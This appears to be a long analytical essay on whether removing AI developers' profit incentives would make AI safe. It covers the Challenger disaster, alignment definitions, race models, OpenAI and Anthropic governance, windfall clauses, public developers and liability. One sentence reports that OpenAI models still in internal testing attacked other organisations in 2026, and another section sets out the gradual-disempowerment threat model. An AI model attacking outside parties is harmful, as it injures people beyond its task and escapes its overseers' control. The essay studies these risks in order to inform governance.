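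The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that NASA had known for years that a failed seal could destroy a shuttle. In July 1985, after an earlier flight came back with a damaged seal, NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches. The manager of the booster project waived it six times in a row. The senior managers who approved the *Challenger* launch knew nothing of the waivers or of the engineers' continuing objections. Stanley Reinartz, a manager below them, confirmed that he had decided not to pass the matter up. The Commission noted that nobody had thought to invite a safety specialist to the conference call where the engineers made their case.

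NASA was still under pressure to launch. Congress and the White House wanted a reliable schedule at internationally competitive prices. NASA planned to reach 24 flights a year by 1990, although the Presidential Commission found that nine flights in 1985 had already strained the system. An agency that keeps to its schedule can expect political support and a secure budget, which are incentives even without a profit. Thiokol was a company with an impatient customer. *Challenger* is therefore good evidence that ending the profit motive would not be enough, but weaker evidence about what would happen if every reward for haste disappeared.

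The sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger disaster gives a reason to think that trouble would remain without bad incentives. She began studying the disaster because it looked like managers had broken safety rules to meet a deadline. After working through about 5,000 pages of testimony, she decided that what she had taken for violations were "completely consistent with NASA rules", as she told Times Higher Education. Engineers could inspect the seals only after a flight. When they found damage, they tried a fix, such as adding heat-resistant putty, and the next shuttle came home safely. After several rounds of this, NASA regarded the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance".

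Success can mislead honest people. Suppose a fault has a one-in-20 chance of destroying a spacecraft on each flight. The chance that ten flights all return safely is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Ten successes would feel like strong evidence of safety, but they are more likely than not even with a fault that dangerous. An AI developer that shortens its tests for several model releases and sees no disaster could wrongly conclude that the shorter tests are safe.

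The Presidential Commission thought it highly unlikely that senior managers would have launched *Challenger* if they had known all the facts. Vaughan's account makes this less certain, because many of the people who knew the seals best had come to accept the damage. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, and seven more astronauts, after insulating foam struck the wing. Vaughan served on the board that investigated, and its report echoed the findings on *Challenger*.

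Better incentives would still have helped. NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations* says the Commission recommended that NASA set a flight rate consistent with its resources, which would relieve the schedule pressure at its source. But a slower schedule would not correct the two other causes listed in AHRQ's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a US health agency's summary of Vaughan's book: different groups kept what they knew to themselves, and people explained away test results they didn't want.

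Independent safety staff with the power to stop a launch would address both more directly, especially if those who want to launch have to show that it is safe. The Thiokol engineers instead had to show that the flight was dangerous, and they did not have enough data to persuade NASA. The safety tester in the earlier example was in the same position when the product manager asked whether he had found anything wrong. A public AI laboratory with promised delivery dates could put its testers in that position too.

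### Honest disagreement about what is ethical

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes two common meanings of "aligned" as applied to AI systems. A system has *direct alignment* if it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of the effect on others. It has *social alignment* if its goals are consistent with society's, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

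They illustrate the difference with two developers. Ted builds a system to screen job applicants and leaves race out of the data to avoid bias. The system picks up on names, addresses and schools that correlate with race, and makes biased decisions anyway. It fails at direct alignment because it does something Ted doesn't want. Mark builds a system that recommends posts to keep people using a social network. He learns that it is making politics much more polarised, and carries on. His system does what he wants but fails at social alignment. Google's training error resembles Ted's problem, and most of the misaligned incentives discussed so far resemble Mark's.

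Removing the reward for engagement would take away Mark's reason to keep promoting it. He would then have to decide what the system should promote instead, and good intentions don't settle that. Suppose he would earn the same from either of two feeds, which affect two equally large groups of users. Feed A is worth 10 to one group and 2 to the other. Feed B is worth 5 to each. If he adds up the benefits, A is better by 12 to 10. If he prioritizes the group that benefits less, B is better by 5 to 2. Both standards have thoughtful defenders.

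Korinek and Balwit accept that nobody can produce a complete ranking that correctly reflects everyone's interests. They think society can produce a partial ordering, which ranks some outcomes and leaves others unranked. A third feed worth 1 to each group would be worse than A and B by either standard, so Mark could rule it out without settling the dispute. A partial ordering covers many of the worst harms, but it doesn't help with cases like A and B.

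Better incentives therefore do little to solve this problem. They might even worsen it, because a company that needs customers has to pay some attention to what other people want, while a laboratory with secure funding and strong convictions can ignore them. The remedy is to make the choice through a procedure that the losing side can accept, such as legislation or a court ruling. Korinek and Balwit argue that social alignment needs governance for this reason, in which society enforces its existing norms on developers and designs new ones for AI systems. Somebody also has to choose a standard before an auditor can check whether Mark's feed meets it.

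### Leaders who sincerely distrust each other

Even people who agree about what is ethical may disagree about who can be trusted to do it. In *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) argues that this distrust explains the AI race better than greed does. He draws on a forthcoming book by the journalist Kevin Roose about the rivalry among Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk. In Cowen's reading, each believes that the others cannot be trusted with extremely powerful AI, and that the world would do best if his own company won. They already have plenty of money. They want power, but each sincerely thinks everyone would be better off if he had it.

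*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) gives evidence that the worry is real. Amodei was discussing the danger that AI could destroy humanity in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said publicly that he feared an arms race and hoped organisations could cooperate, but he later co-founded a competitor. Also in 2017, his policy adviser, Page Hedley, suggested to OpenAI's executives that a coalition of laboratories might prevent such a race. Hedley recalls that Greg Brockman, the company's president, kept asking "How do we win?"

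These early warnings make it hard to believe that the leaders invented the danger to help their businesses. They don't show how much money and status influence the same people now. Cowen treats spending on computing as the best guide to what leaders really want, and points out that it kept rising while they talked about a pause. But a leader who wanted only profit would also have kept spending, so we can't tell the two motives apart this way. Sincere worry doesn't force anyone to race, either. Alexander reports that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. He then started a non-profit that warns about AI. To join the race, a worried person also has to believe that he would handle the technology better than his rivals.

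In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, this belief can be dangerous even with no money at stake, because the measure of enmity, *e*, covers any reason for minding a rival's success. With three teams and both *μ* and *e* at 1, as before, the safety level is one third and the chance of disaster is 67%. Suppose a quarter of the enmity comes from money and the rest from distrust. Removing the money lowers *e* to 0.75, which raises the safety level to 0.44 but still leaves a 56% chance of disaster.

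So removing profit would reduce this problem if money adds to the rivalry, but wouldn't end it. It could also leave AI development to the people who most want control for its own sake. Leaders who distrust each other need limits that bind all of them and evidence that the others are complying, because each would treat an unverified promise as a trick. Cowen is relaxed about the rivalry and hopes for a rough tie between all the large developers, which would at least prevent any one from gaining overwhelming power. But in the race models, a close contest between many developers reduces safety.

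### One mistaken developer is enough

Suppose five developers can each release the same harmful system. All of them want to do good, and they trust each other. Each studies the system carefully but has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9^5, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one releases the system is about 41%.

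The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this the unilateralist's curse. It arises whenever several people can each take an action that affects everyone, because the decision then falls to whoever is most optimistic about the result. One of their examples is a scientist who reveals a dangerous discovery that most of his colleagues wanted to keep secret. The curse gets worse as more people are able to act, and with ten developers the chance of a release rises to 65%.

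Better incentives help to the extent that they make each judgement more accurate. If longer testing halved the error rate to 5%, the chance that one of the five developers releases the system would fall to 23%. A change in who gets to decide has a much larger effect. The table assumes that developers also have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a useful system to be harmful:

| Rule for release | Chance that a harmful system comes out | Chance that a useful system never comes out |
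| --- | --- | --- |
| Any one developer can release | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three of the five have to agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five have to agree | 0.001% | 41% |

Giving every developer a veto thus creates the opposite problem, in which the most pessimistic developer decides. A majority vote does well in both columns.

A developer could also apply this reasoning alone. If harmful and safe systems are equally common, and one developer thinks a system is safe while the other four think it is harmful, the odds are 729 to 1 that it is harmful. The developer who disagrees should therefore distrust its own judgement and wait. This requires no regulator, but the developer has to know what the others concluded. It also has to believe that they judged as carefully and honestly as it did, and Cowen's leaders would not believe that.

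Real developers read the same research and run similar tests, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. If all five always made the same mistakes, the chance of a harmful release would be only 10%, but a majority vote would not reduce it. Joint decisions work best when the people making them have used different methods, which is an argument for including outsiders.

Publishing every finding immediately removes the incentive to race in Gan's model, but it would make the curse worse. More people would be able to build and release the system, and any one of them could make the mistake.

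### Misuse by criminals and governments

A model with perfect direct alignment does what its operator wants, even if the operator stole it. If one user in a million wanted to do serious harm, a service with a billion users would have a thousand such users. Developers have some reason to overlook this, because checks on users cost money and annoy honest customers. Removing the reward for growth would therefore help a little, but it wouldn't change what a thief gains. A developer with no commercial interests might even increase the danger by giving its models away, since it can't recall a downloaded copy the way it can close a customer's account. Identity checks, monitoring, criminal law and security against theft deal with misuse more directly. Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, for instance, covers monitoring after launch, action against accounts and a trusted-access programme.

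Governments are harder to restrain because they make the laws. A state's reasons for wanting autonomous weapons or mass surveillance don't depend on AI companies' profits. A developer with no sales to lose would find it easier to refuse such a state than Anthropic did in its dispute with the US military. Refusing would be harder for a developer that depended on that state for funding, and if the government ran development itself, nobody outside it could refuse. Constitutional limits and independent courts can restrain a government's use of AI at home. To restrain each other, states would need an agreement that each side can verify, for much the same reason that distrustful companies need one.

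### Harm from many acceptable choices

Harms that involve no wrongdoing are the hardest to prevent by reforming AI developers. Suppose an accounting firm replaces some of its staff with an AI system that is cheaper and makes fewer errors. The firm treats the departing staff generously, and its clients pay less. Most ethical standards would accept that choice. But if nearly every employer makes it, most people could lose their income and the influence that comes with being needed.

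Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that a long series of such steps could permanently deprive humanity of control over its future, without any AI system rebelling. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep these systems in line partly through deliberate acts such as voting and shopping, and partly because the systems cannot run without human work.
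3. If AI takes over that work, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when companies use their wealth to shape the law.
6. If the drift continues, people eventually lose the ability to command resources or influence events, perhaps even to meet their basic needs.

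The economic argument is that companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. If wages dwindle, companies will have more reason to serve whoever controls the AI. The political argument is similar, because a state funded by taxes on AI profits has little financial reason to give its citizens a say. Resisting these changes will be hard, since a company that insists on close human oversight could lose business to one that doesn't.

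The argument depends heavily on AI becoming better than people at almost all work. When earlier machines took over particular tasks, people moved to others. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI can compete for the new tasks as well. They also accept that people might stay rich for a long time through owning stock or receiving public payments, even as their share of economic power shrinks. It is uncertain whether their political rights would shrink too. Norway has remained a democracy with a large income from oil, which suggests that a state with strong institutions can keep representing its citizens even when it depends less on their taxes. But Norway still needs its citizens as workers, soldiers and officials, while the argument concerns a world in which states no longer need people for these roles.

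Removing AI developers' misaligned incentives would leave this problem largely untouched, because the pressure comes from everyone who adopts AI. Slower development would give societies more time to adapt, but more trustworthy models could speed up the process, since employers will hand over more work to a system they can rely on. Liability fits poorly because no single employer causes an identifiable injury. The mechanisms that might work are public, such as taxation, wider ownership of AI companies and legal protection for the role of people in government. States would need to coordinate them, or those that kept people in charge could fall behind those that didn't. Kulveit and colleagues propose some ways to slow the process, but they write that nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping it.

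## Changing who owns and controls the developer

Changing who owns a developer is the most direct way to try to remove its financial incentives. Owners choose a company's directors and directors choose its leaders, so if none of them could profit from an early launch, none would have a financial reason to push for one. OpenAI and Anthropic have both built versions of this idea into their structures, and both have had to reconcile it with the need to raise more money than donors would give.

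### Five legal forms

A nonprofit has no owners. It can charge for its products and keep what it earns, but it can't pay profits to investors, and its directors owe their duties to its mission. This structure removes only part of the financial incentive. In the release example, a nonprofit laboratory would still take in an extra $10 million by releasing early. It couldn't pay this out as profit, but it could spend it on computing or salaries, and its leaders might badly want both.

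Capped returns are a compromise in which investors can profit up to a fixed multiple of what they put in, and anything beyond that goes to a nonprofit. With a cap of 100 times the investment, someone who invests $10 million can receive at most $1 billion. Below the cap, an extra dollar of profit is worth as much to investors as in any other company, so the cap removes the reward for extreme success but not the ordinary reward for launching early.

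A public benefit corporation (PBC) can pay its shareholders without limit. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's public benefit, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good. Directors with this duty could lawfully wait for the safety tests, but they could usually defend an early release too, because the law doesn't set how much weight each interest gets.

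Both companies are incorporated in Delaware, where only shareholders can sue a PBC's directors for neglecting the balance. In a listed company, they must own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offering price, $2 million worth is about 24,000 shares. Someone harmed by the company's model would have to sue on other grounds. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* concedes that PBC status permits directors to weigh the public interest but doesn't make them accountable to the public.

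A trust can make a developer somewhat more accountable. It holds special shares that let it elect directors but pay it nothing, so the people choosing the directors don't gain from higher profits. Another option is public ownership, in which a government funds the developer and appoints its leaders.

| Form | Who chooses the directors | Who can go to court over the mission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nonprofit | Usually the existing directors | The state attorney general |
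| Capped-profit company under a nonprofit | The nonprofit | The attorney general, through the nonprofit |
| PBC | Shareholders | Shareholders with a large enough stake |
| PBC with a trust | Trustees and shareholders | Those shareholders, and anyone the trust agreement names |
| Public developer | The government | Depends on the law that created it |

### OpenAI's capped-profit company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to expand its research, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Training larger models took far more computing than donations could buy, and competitors such as Google could offer researchers shares as well as salaries. The subsidiary let OpenAI give investors and employees a stake. OpenAI capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their money. Microsoft invested $1 billion that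 year.

The nonprofit kept legal control of the whole enterprise, but it now relied on an investor for computing power and on employees whose wealth would grow with the company's value. The investor and the employees were free to leave.

### The dismissal of November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Investors had no vote. Within days, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned after five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

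Many observers concluded that financial interests had outweighed OpenAI's mission. Employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and Sam Altman's dismissal put that deal at risk. On this view, a board controls an AI developer only while its staff and computing resources remain with it.

Others blame how the board acted. It gave employees almost no explanation, told Microsoft only moments before the public announcement, and had no permanent successor ready. Staff might have reacted differently if they had heard specific evidence. If so, the lesson is more about these directors than about nonprofit control.

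People also disagree about whether safety concerns contributed to Sam Altman's firing. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the law firm that reviewed the events for the company found that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. Two months later, Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, the breakdown of trust was partly about safety.

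Employees could both admire Altman and want to sell their shares, so the speed of the reversal doesn't prove that they acted for money. But it shows that a legal power to dismiss a leader is weak if the leader can take the employees with him. A narrower power might last longer, since few employees would resign over a committee's decision to delay a model by six weeks.

### The 2025 restructuring

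Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* reports that the dispute prompted OpenAI's effort to restructure. In December 2024 the company proposed to turn its business into an ordinary PBC and leave the nonprofit as a separate charity. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the plan, points out that this charity would have had no explicit connection to AI safety.

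The main pressure to restructure was the need for capital. OpenAI argued that restructuring would let it raise the money its mission required. Investors also wanted the change, and a funding round of up to $40 billion, led by the Japanese investor SoftBank, could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, reviewed OpenAI's recapitalization plan for a year. After they intervened, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). A public benefit corporation without a nonprofit above it, such as Anthropic, has no equivalent public official to answer to.

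Under the agreement that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, the nonprofit kept the power to appoint and remove every director of the new PBC. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, which is much stricter than the usual duty to balance the two. In the release example, they would count the $30 million of expected harm and ignore the extra $10 million of sales. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can also halt a release, even one that falls within the company's own risk limits.

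OpenAI removed the cap, and all its shareholders now own ordinary stock with no limit on returns. When the restructuring closed, Microsoft held about 27%, current and former employees and other investors held 47%, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26%, a stake worth roughly $130 billion.

The OpenAI Foundation is supposed to restrain the company, but its stake gives it a large interest in the company's growth. If a safety delay reduced OpenAI's value by 1%, the Foundation would lose about $1.3 billion on paper. The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Suppose one strategy would certainly multiply the price by eight over that period, and a riskier one had an equal chance of multiplying it by 14 or leaving it unchanged. The riskier strategy has a lower average multiple, 7.5, but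 it is the only one under which the Foundation could receive the extra shares.

OpenAI presents the stake as a strength because it ties the Foundation's resources to the company's success. The directors can't keep the money, which the Foundation would spend on its mission. But a director who cares about that spending has a reason to favour growth that is harder to resist than greed because it is respectable.

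Critics doubt that the nonprofit will use its powers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called its control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The 2023 dismissal is a partial counterexample, but not an encouraging one.

OpenAI's leaders seem to regard a stock market listing as a further source of pressure. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Altman said in September 2026 that OpenAI would delay its share offering until it could "make confident safety decisions". At the same time, the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who also expect returns.

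### Anthropic's trust and its share offering

Anthropic's founders, most of whom had worked at OpenAI, set up their company as a public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2021. Two years later, Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trust has the right to elect and remove a majority of the directors, and the trustees choose their own successors. Anthropic made this change before investors could force one on it, to protect decisions it expected to matter far beyond the company.

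An unfilled vacancy suspended the trust's majority on Anthropic's board, although the rules still entitled it to one. Before the share offering, the trust filled four of the seven seats, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a pseudonymous post by loops (2026). One of those four directors resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still empty in early October. That left three directors from the trust and three others, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who could break a tie.

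The trust's other powers are limited or unclear. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, under the share-offering documents, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, reports that the trust can block important decisions under terms the company had not disclosed. loops found that the trust has a right to advance notice of certain actions, such as giving a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and supposes that it would then act through its directors.

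The founders of Anthropic hold a special share with 50.1% of the vote, which elects the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Without it, selling shares to the public in November 2026 could have given outside investors those seats. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the purpose was to insulate the founders from shareholder pressure. If the founders can't reach a majority among themselves, their share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Amazon and Google mostly hold non-voting shares.

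Anthropic thus raised capital while giving up very little control. Investors who want faster launches can't vote out the board, but they can sell their shares, and a lower share price makes the next round of funding more expensive and the employees and founders poorer. Each founder owns about 240 million shares, worth nearly $20 billion at the offering price, and has pledged to give away 80% of them. A 1% fall in the price would still take about $40 million from what each founder keeps.

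As Mowshowitz reads it, the founders and employees can also overrule the trust if they act together. Some check is sensible, because trustees who appoint their own successors could otherwise do great damage and stay in office. But the people who hold this check also own many shares. At Anthropic, they could win by voting, whereas the alliance of employees and a chief executive that defeated OpenAI's board had to threaten to walk out.

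The founders' share lapses once, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the company that holds it. The board would then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which slows hostile takeovers, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The trust would have the most power at that point, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its four trustees in October were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. They know a lot about running institutions and assessing evidence, but none is known mainly for work on AI safety.

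### The windfall clause

A developer could also keep its owners but promise to give away some of its profits. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the *windfall clause*, a binding promise to donate a share of any profits that are enormous relative to the world economy. A company would sign it long before knowing whether it will succeed.

Suppose the clause requires a company to give away half of any annual profit above 1% of world output. If world output is $120 trillion, the threshold is $1.2 trillion. A company with a profit of $2 trillion would give away $400 billion, and one with a profit of $50 billion would give away nothing. A company can therefore sign without hurting its current business or its ability to pay staff, because the clause applies only to profits it will probably never make.

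In Gan's race model, such a promise would weaken the reason to hurry. When the prize made up half of what each developer expected, the hurdle for accepting a month's delay was 8.25%. If all three developers promised away half the prize, it would make up only a third of what each expected, and the hurdle would become

0.75% + 0.075 × 2 × 1/3 = 5.75%

In this model, even a windfall clause that promised away the whole prize would lower the hurdle only to 0.75%, whereas a common limit on developers' speed lowered it to 0.25%.

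The clause has no effect on the choice in the release example, because an extra $10 million is far below the threshold. It wouldn't give the testers back their two weeks. It also wouldn't restrain a leader who races because he distrusts his rivals, since he would still control the technology after giving the money away.

OpenAI's cap on investors' returns was similar to a windfall clause, and it lasted six years. The promise was easy to make in 2019, when few people expected investors to reach the cap. By 2025 the company was worth about $500 billion, the cap had become an obstacle to raising money, and OpenAI removed it. Any windfall clause faces the same danger, because the promise becomes more expensive to keep as success gets closer. To guard against this, a signatory would have to give somebody outside the company the right to sue for the money and to veto changes to the terms.

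Anthropic has put 846.8 million non-voting shares, about 5% of the company, into its own Public Benefit Fund. At the offering price, they were worth about $70 billion. Unlike a windfall clause, this shares the gains at every level of success, but about 95% of them still go to the other shareholders.

### Public developers

A government could instead run its own AI developer to compete with private ones. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that a cautious public developer can make society better off in some circumstances. If it gets to AGI first, the AGI is more likely to be safe. Its caution can also slow private companies. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that, in their model, competitors slow down when one developer convincingly commits to moving slowly. A law that puts safety first is a more convincing commitment than a chief executive's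 promise, though a later government could amend it.

An example with invented numbers shows why the result holds only in some circumstances. Suppose that private developers have a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe. A public developer then enters, with a 20% chance of arriving first and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. If the private companies didn't react, the overall risk would be 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 40% = 34%. If they slowed down enough to lower their own risk to 35%, the overall risk would be 30%. But they might hurry to beat the new rival, and if that pushed their own risk above 47.5%, the overall risk would be higher than the original 40%.

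Caution can slow a public developer down and reduce its chance of arriving first. If a very slow one arrived first only one time in 20, a rise in the private companies' risk from 40% to about 42% would be enough to cancel the benefit. To do much good by winning, a public developer has to be fast enough to have a real chance and still spend heavily on safety, which takes a lot of public money.

The best-known public model is Apertus, an open language model released in September 2025 by two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre. The developers documented its training data and excluded material from websites that had opted out of AI training. This is good evidence that a public developer can meet a standard of consent that many companies have resisted. We can learn little from it about races between developers, because Apertus was far smaller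 than the leading companies' models and gave those companies no reason to speed up or slow down.

Public ownership may not end the race, because states compete too. The United States built the first atomic bomb in a public project because it feared Germany would build one first, and it continued after Germany surrendered. A government that wants AI for military advantage could push its own laboratory harder than shareholders would, and the *Challenger* disaster showed that a public agency can rush even without shareholders. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume a public developer that puts safety first, so their result doesn't show how to make a government want one.

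A joint laboratory like the one O'Neill and colleagues propose would partly answer this objection, because member states would have less reason to race each other. But the main rivals, the United States and China, would both have to join and share research that they treat as a source of power.

Public ownership also makes the state responsible for regulating itself. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split the two jobs in 1974, after years of complaints that the commission put promotion ahead of safety. A public AI laboratory would need a regulator outside the ministry that funds it.

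### Ownership and the five conditions

Judging from aviation, a substitute has to change the developer's actual choices, act before irreversible harm, detect breaches, be independent of those who stand to gain, and bind rivals. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee best meets the first condition because it can block the release of a particular model. Anthropic's trust acts less directly, by choosing most of the directors who supervise the people making those decisions. A windfall clause doesn't affect decisions about individual releases.

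Unlike damages, all these arrangements can work before anyone suffers harm. But a power over releases may still come too late. OpenAI's models were still undergoing internal tests when they attacked other organisations in 2026. The committee can also order other precautions if it knows they are necessary.

Its knowledge comes mostly from the company. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, can attend every meeting of the PBC's board and receives all the information its directors regularly get. The California agreement also requires an annual public report on progress towards the mission, and requires senior managers to be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. These measures improve on a private company's usual secrecy. But the two employees who warned about poor monitoring wrote to executives, and directors can act on such a warning only if it reaches them.

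Independence varies more. Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake, but Anthropic used an exemption in the stock exchange's rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that handles board nominations. At OpenAI, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the PBC's board after the restructuring. The California agreement required one of the seven to leave the PBC's board within a year and the rest to take annual training on their separate duties to each body. Training seems unlikely to make directors judge strictly the decisions they helped make on the other board.

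A developer's charter does not bind its competitors. A government could bind those in its own country by nationalising all of them, but foreign companies would continue. Anthropic has done a lot to free itself from its shareholders, but competition still limits how it will use that freedom. In Mowshowitz's reading of the share-offering documents, the company will admit outside evaluators whether or not its rivals do, but will slow its development only if the rest of the industry does too.

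## Making developers pay for harm

Unlike a company's charter, a country's courts can make every developer within their reach pay for the harm it causes. This offsets the gain from releasing early but doesn't remove it. In the release example, early release would still bring in an extra $10 million, but the firm waits if it has to pay for all $30 million of expected harm.

The firm will wait if its expected payments exceed the $10 million it would gain from rushing, which is a third of the expected harm. Courts could therefore miss many of the victims and still change the firm's decision, though they would have much less room for error if the gain from rushing were nearly as large as the harm. Charging for harm can also slow a race. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 33% when each developer takes into account all the hazard its own research adds.

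### Negligence and strict liability

Under a *negligence* rule, a developer pays for harm only if it took less care than a court thinks it should have. Under *strict liability*, it pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2005) describes negligence as the dominant rule, with strict liability applying mainly to especially dangerous activities such as using explosives.

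In Shavell's model, an injurer spends *x* on care, which leaves a probability *p*(*x*) of an accident that does harm *h*. The best level of care makes the total cost, *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, as small as possible. Here is an invented example for a product that could do $300 million of harm:

| Testing | Cost of testing, $ million | Chance of harm | Expected harm, $ million | Total, $ million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
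| None | 0 | 10% | 30 | 30 |
| Standard | 10 | 4% | 12 | 22 |
| Exhaustive | 25 | 3% | 9 | 34 |

Both rules lead the firm to choose standard testing. Under strict liability, the firm pays the whole total, which is lowest with standard testing, at 22. Under negligence, if courts expect standard testing, the firm pays 10 for the tests and owes nothing more, whereas skipping them would cost it 30.

The choice of rule also affects whether the firm launches the product. If the product would earn $15 million before these costs, launching it leaves society as a whole $7 million worse off. Under strict liability, the firm would bear that $7 million loss, so it drops the product. Under negligence, it launches and makes $5 million, because the victims bear the remaining $12 million of expected harm. This difference matters for AI if a model can still be dangerous after its developer has taken every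 known precaution.

A negligence rule is also harder for courts to apply than strict liability, because they have to decide how much testing the firm should have done and find out how much it did. They can't account for care they can't observe, such as how hard the testers thought about misuse. Strict liability rewards that care too, because a firm that causes fewer accidents pays less in damages. The main drawback of strict liability is that victims who expect full compensation have less reason to be careful themselves, so courts often reduce or deny compensation to careless victims.

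### Insurance, taxes and subsidies

A government can also require developers to carry insurance, so that there is money to compensate victims. The insurer has a reason to inspect each developer and charge the riskier ones more. If it can't tell careful developers from careless ones, both pay the same premium, and the insurance weakens their reason to take care.

Since 1957, American law has required nuclear operators to have financial cover for accidents. Each operator must now also contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident at any reactor, which gives operators a reason to care about each other's safety. But the law caps what they owe at roughly $16 billion in total.

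A tax makes developers pay for risk before anyone suffers harm. In the release example, a $25 million tax on early release would have the same effect as making the firm pay for the rest of the harm, and no victim would have to sue. But the government would have to estimate the harm in advance.

A subsidy for waiting works too. If the government paid the firm $6 million to finish its tests, waiting would be worth $96 million to the firm, compared with $95 million for early release. But taxpayers would pay for the firm's good conduct, and the extra income could draw more developers into the industry, which makes things worse in most of the race models.

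When one company supplies a model and another builds a product on it, the law must also determine which of them pays for harm. Tsoy found that making the supplier liable gave results similar to making its customers liable, probably because the two sides bargain over the fee for the model and either can pass on part of the cost. This finding applies only to everyday accidents.

### Liability or regulation

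Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, names four things that decide whether liability or regulation controls a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

Liability mostly makes better use of knowledge about AI risks than regulation does, because developers know their own models better than any regulator. A developer that has to pay for harm can act on what it knows without having to persuade an official. There are exceptions, such as when a government has secret intelligence about who is trying to misuse a model.

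Regulation has an advantage over lawsuits when harm is thinly spread, slow to appear or hard to trace, because victims are then less likely to sue. A biased pricing system that overcharges ten million people by $20 each does $200 million of harm, but nobody would hire a lawyer to recover $20. A class action, in which one case covers everyone affected, partly solves this, but only if somebody notices the bias.

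Running costs are the least clear of the four. Lawsuits are expensive, but they happen only after harm, whereas a regulator has to inspect developers that would never have hurt anyone.

Shavell concluded that governments should directly constrain activities that pose serious hazards to health or the environment, and leave more ordinary accidents mainly to liability. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1984) also modeled a case where both systems fall short, because the regulator doesn't know enough about each firm's risk and firms expect to escape some lawsuits or be unable to pay. Using both is generally best for society in that case. For AI, this could mean leaving a chatbot's bad refund advice to the courts and having a regulator handle the risk of AI helping with biological weapons.

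### Harm larger than the company

A company is *judgment-proof* if it can't pay for the full harm it causes. Liability doesn't fully deter such a company. Consider a company worth $1 trillion that is about to release a model with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion. But the company can't lose more than it has, so it expects to pay at most 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. If a $20 billion precaution would remove the risk, its benefit to society would be five times its cost, but the company would refuse it.

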